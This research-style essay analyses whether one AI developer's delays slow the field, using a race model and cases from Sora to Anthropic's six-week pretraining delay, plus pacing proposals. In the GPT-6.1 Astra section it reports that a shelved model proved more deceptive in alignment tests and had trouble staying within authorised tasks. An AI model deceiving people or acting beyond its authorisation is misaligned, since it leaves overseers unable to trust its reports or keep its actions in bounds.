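The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its precaution by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e, so the cut brings a gain of ε·s·e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and a disaster is now more likely in those cases, which costs ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

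s = μ / (e·n),

or s = 1 if μ is at least e·n. More teams and more enmity both lead to less precaution. A large μ leads to more, because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own ability x, it chooses s = x / (e·n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the strongest team always wins. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it takes more risk when the race is close.

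With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own ability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking (a large μ). With μ = 4 and enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

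The model doesn't include time, but if a higher score means an earlier finish, it also gives a rough idea of how much one team's withdrawal would slow the race. When μ = 2, the best of five teams has an average ability of 1.67. Removing a random team lowers this to 1.60, but removing the best team lowers it to 1.33. One developer's delay therefore changes little if there are many competitors and the developer isn't the leader, but most of the real cases involve leaders.

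The model also assumes that the teams' abilities are independent, although real followers learn from leaders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that is ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If they are right, a leader's delay could slow everyone because rivalry matters, so a slower field after a delay would not be evidence against the claim that rivalry drives the pace.

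### Sora and DALL-E 2

OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024 but gave access only to testers and some artists. Paying customers could use it from 9 December, 298 days later. Other companies released many video generators in the meantime:

| Month in 2024 | Generators |
|---|---|
| June | Kling (Kuaishou), Dream Machine (Luma AI) |
| July | Gen-3 Alpha (Runway), Vidu (Shengshu) |
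| August | CogVideoX (Zhipu, now Z.ai), open-weight |
| September | Hailuo's first video model (MiniMax) |
| October | Mochi 1 (Genmo), open-weight; Pika 1.5 (Pika) |
| November | LTX-Video (Lightricks), open-weight |
| December | HunyuanVideo (Tencent), open-weight |

Google and Meta also showed their own generators, Veo and Movie Gen, without opening them to everyone.

OpenAI released Sora ten months after previewing it, but if Kling was comparable to the previewed model, the public waited about four months at most for video generation of that quality. The delay may have held back public access by even less, because the previewed model wasn't ready to sell. That autumn, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said the company still had to improve the model, deal with problems such as impersonation and find more compute. The version it released, Sora Turbo, was much faster than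 the previewed one.

OpenAI lost its lead because of the delay. In February Sora's clips had looked far better than anything on the market, but by December customers had several alternatives. A week after the launch, Google announced Veo 2, which people preferred to Sora Turbo in Google's own tests.

However, OpenAI disclosed the idea while holding back the product. Along with the preview, it published a report describing Sora as a diffusion model built on a transformer and trained on compressed patches of video. Rivals could see that the approach worked and roughly how. Some of the generators in the table may have come out sooner because of the preview, so the case can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had stayed silent.

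OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. Midjourney opened its generator to the public in July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights on 22 August. OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 28 September. The timing suggests that competition helped end the restriction, though OpenAI credited improvements in its safety systems.

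### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic reportedly withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under US export-control orders. If so, the interruption was probably short. Epoch AI dates the launch to 9 June, while Moonshot's Randy Xian dates it to 1 July. A return on 1 July would explain the difference, and the model would then have been unavailable for at most about three weeks. It was in use by August, when staff at SemiAnalysis preferred it for their daily work.

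No rival overtook it in that time. Epoch AI's table covers models released up to 13 August, and none scores higher than Fable 5's 162.5. The closest later models were Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161.1. The intervals overlap, however.

A withdrawn model keeps its score in the table. Without Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, would have led with 161.7 points. The withdrawal would therefore have lowered the best score available to customers by 0.8 points, or about 20 days of progress at 14 points a year. No other model released by 13 August beat GPT-5.5 Pro. The three-week withdrawal was too short for a rival to train a new model in response, so the case is weak evidence of whether competitors would have filled a longer gap.

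OpenAI itself chose to delay a model in the autumn. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

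OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in mid-September. By 22 November Google's Gemini 4 held the first three places on Arena, and by early December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index. These results are consistent with a race in which a developer that delays loses its place, but the three rankings measure different things, and OpenAI might have lost the lead even if it had released GPT-6.1 on time. Its rivals were already well into developing their own models, so the frontier could keep moving without any reaction from them to the delay.

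Shelving a finished model also doesn't stop research on the next one. For example, when OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, most of the compute they lost went to other models.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

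Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This could slow the company for longer than postponing the run will, because it leaves fewer people working to make models more capable.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement alone would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

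The group's forecasts come from its AI Futures Model, which tracks the growth of effective compute and how much AI speeds up its own development. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how they estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder". They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

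The model originally set this threshold from METR's time horizons. The forecasters now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend. If uplift rose from 1.5 to 2, uplift minus 1 would double from 0.5 to 1.

The estimated delay is so short partly because research continues while the training run is delayed. In the earlier hypothetical, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from chips and threefold from better methods. A run that starts 42 days late can use methods that are 42 days newer, which recovers about 19 days of progress (42 × ln 3 / ln 12). If the company's chip supply has also grown at the usual rate, it recovers the other 23 days. The finished model arrives late but is as strong as the trend predicts for its new date. The main loss is that researchers get a better assistant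 six weeks later.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this practice continued throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

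Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay exceeds the wait because each late model also makes the next one later. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind. The agreement between the two analyses is weak support for either, since both depend on the same model.

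Even the small estimate may be too high. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway, in which case it would have given up nothing. Investors didn't treat the announcement as a serious setback. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh, though they had fallen below their initial sale price the week before.

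Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right. Anthropic could lose its place by delaying six weeks, and the delay could still hardly change when anyone reaches a dangerous level of ability, as one would expect from the argument about rivalry. But the estimate is a forecast, and the postponed run has not begun.

The effect of one company's delay on the frontier may also be impossible to detect. If every developer stopped for six weeks, the ECI would end up about 1.6 points below its trend, while the 90% interval for Fable 5 extends about three points either side of its score. A slowdown caused by one company would be much smaller, and it would be indistinguishable from measurement error.

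Developers also choose when to delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader takes more care when it is further ahead. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic felt freer to wait because Chinese companies had begun to fall behind. If companies delay mainly when they would lose little ground by waiting, these cases will understate how much ground they would lose in a closer race.

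### Limits that every company would share

An agreed limit would slow all competitors together, so none would have to give up its place. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days on its own. Fear of falling behind could explain the shorter wait, although 14 days may also simply be a first trial.

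Support for joint action had been growing since the summer, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress.

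On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Their colleague Pachocki had suggested basing such limits on perplexity and other measurements.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a simple limit of this kind would help, but less than other measures. One of their objections is that companies could get around it. For example, a developer could make a model bad at predicting the letter Z, which a very capable model doesn't need to use. The model's perplexity would look worse, but its useful abilities would stay the same.

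The requirement to prove safety also has problems. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while under strong pressure to let development continue. A rule that blocks only the use of dangerous models also lets research continue, as it did during the delays of 2026. Lifland would prefer to cap the compute companies use for AI research, which would restrict a direct input to progress.

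A limit among American companies would not cover China. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he opposes a pause and wants to keep export controls.

Companies can enforce a shared limit only if they can check one another's progress, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model this knowledge makes an unrestrained race more dangerous. If the agreement broke down, each company would know exactly how close its rivals were. Secrecy would avoid this, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.
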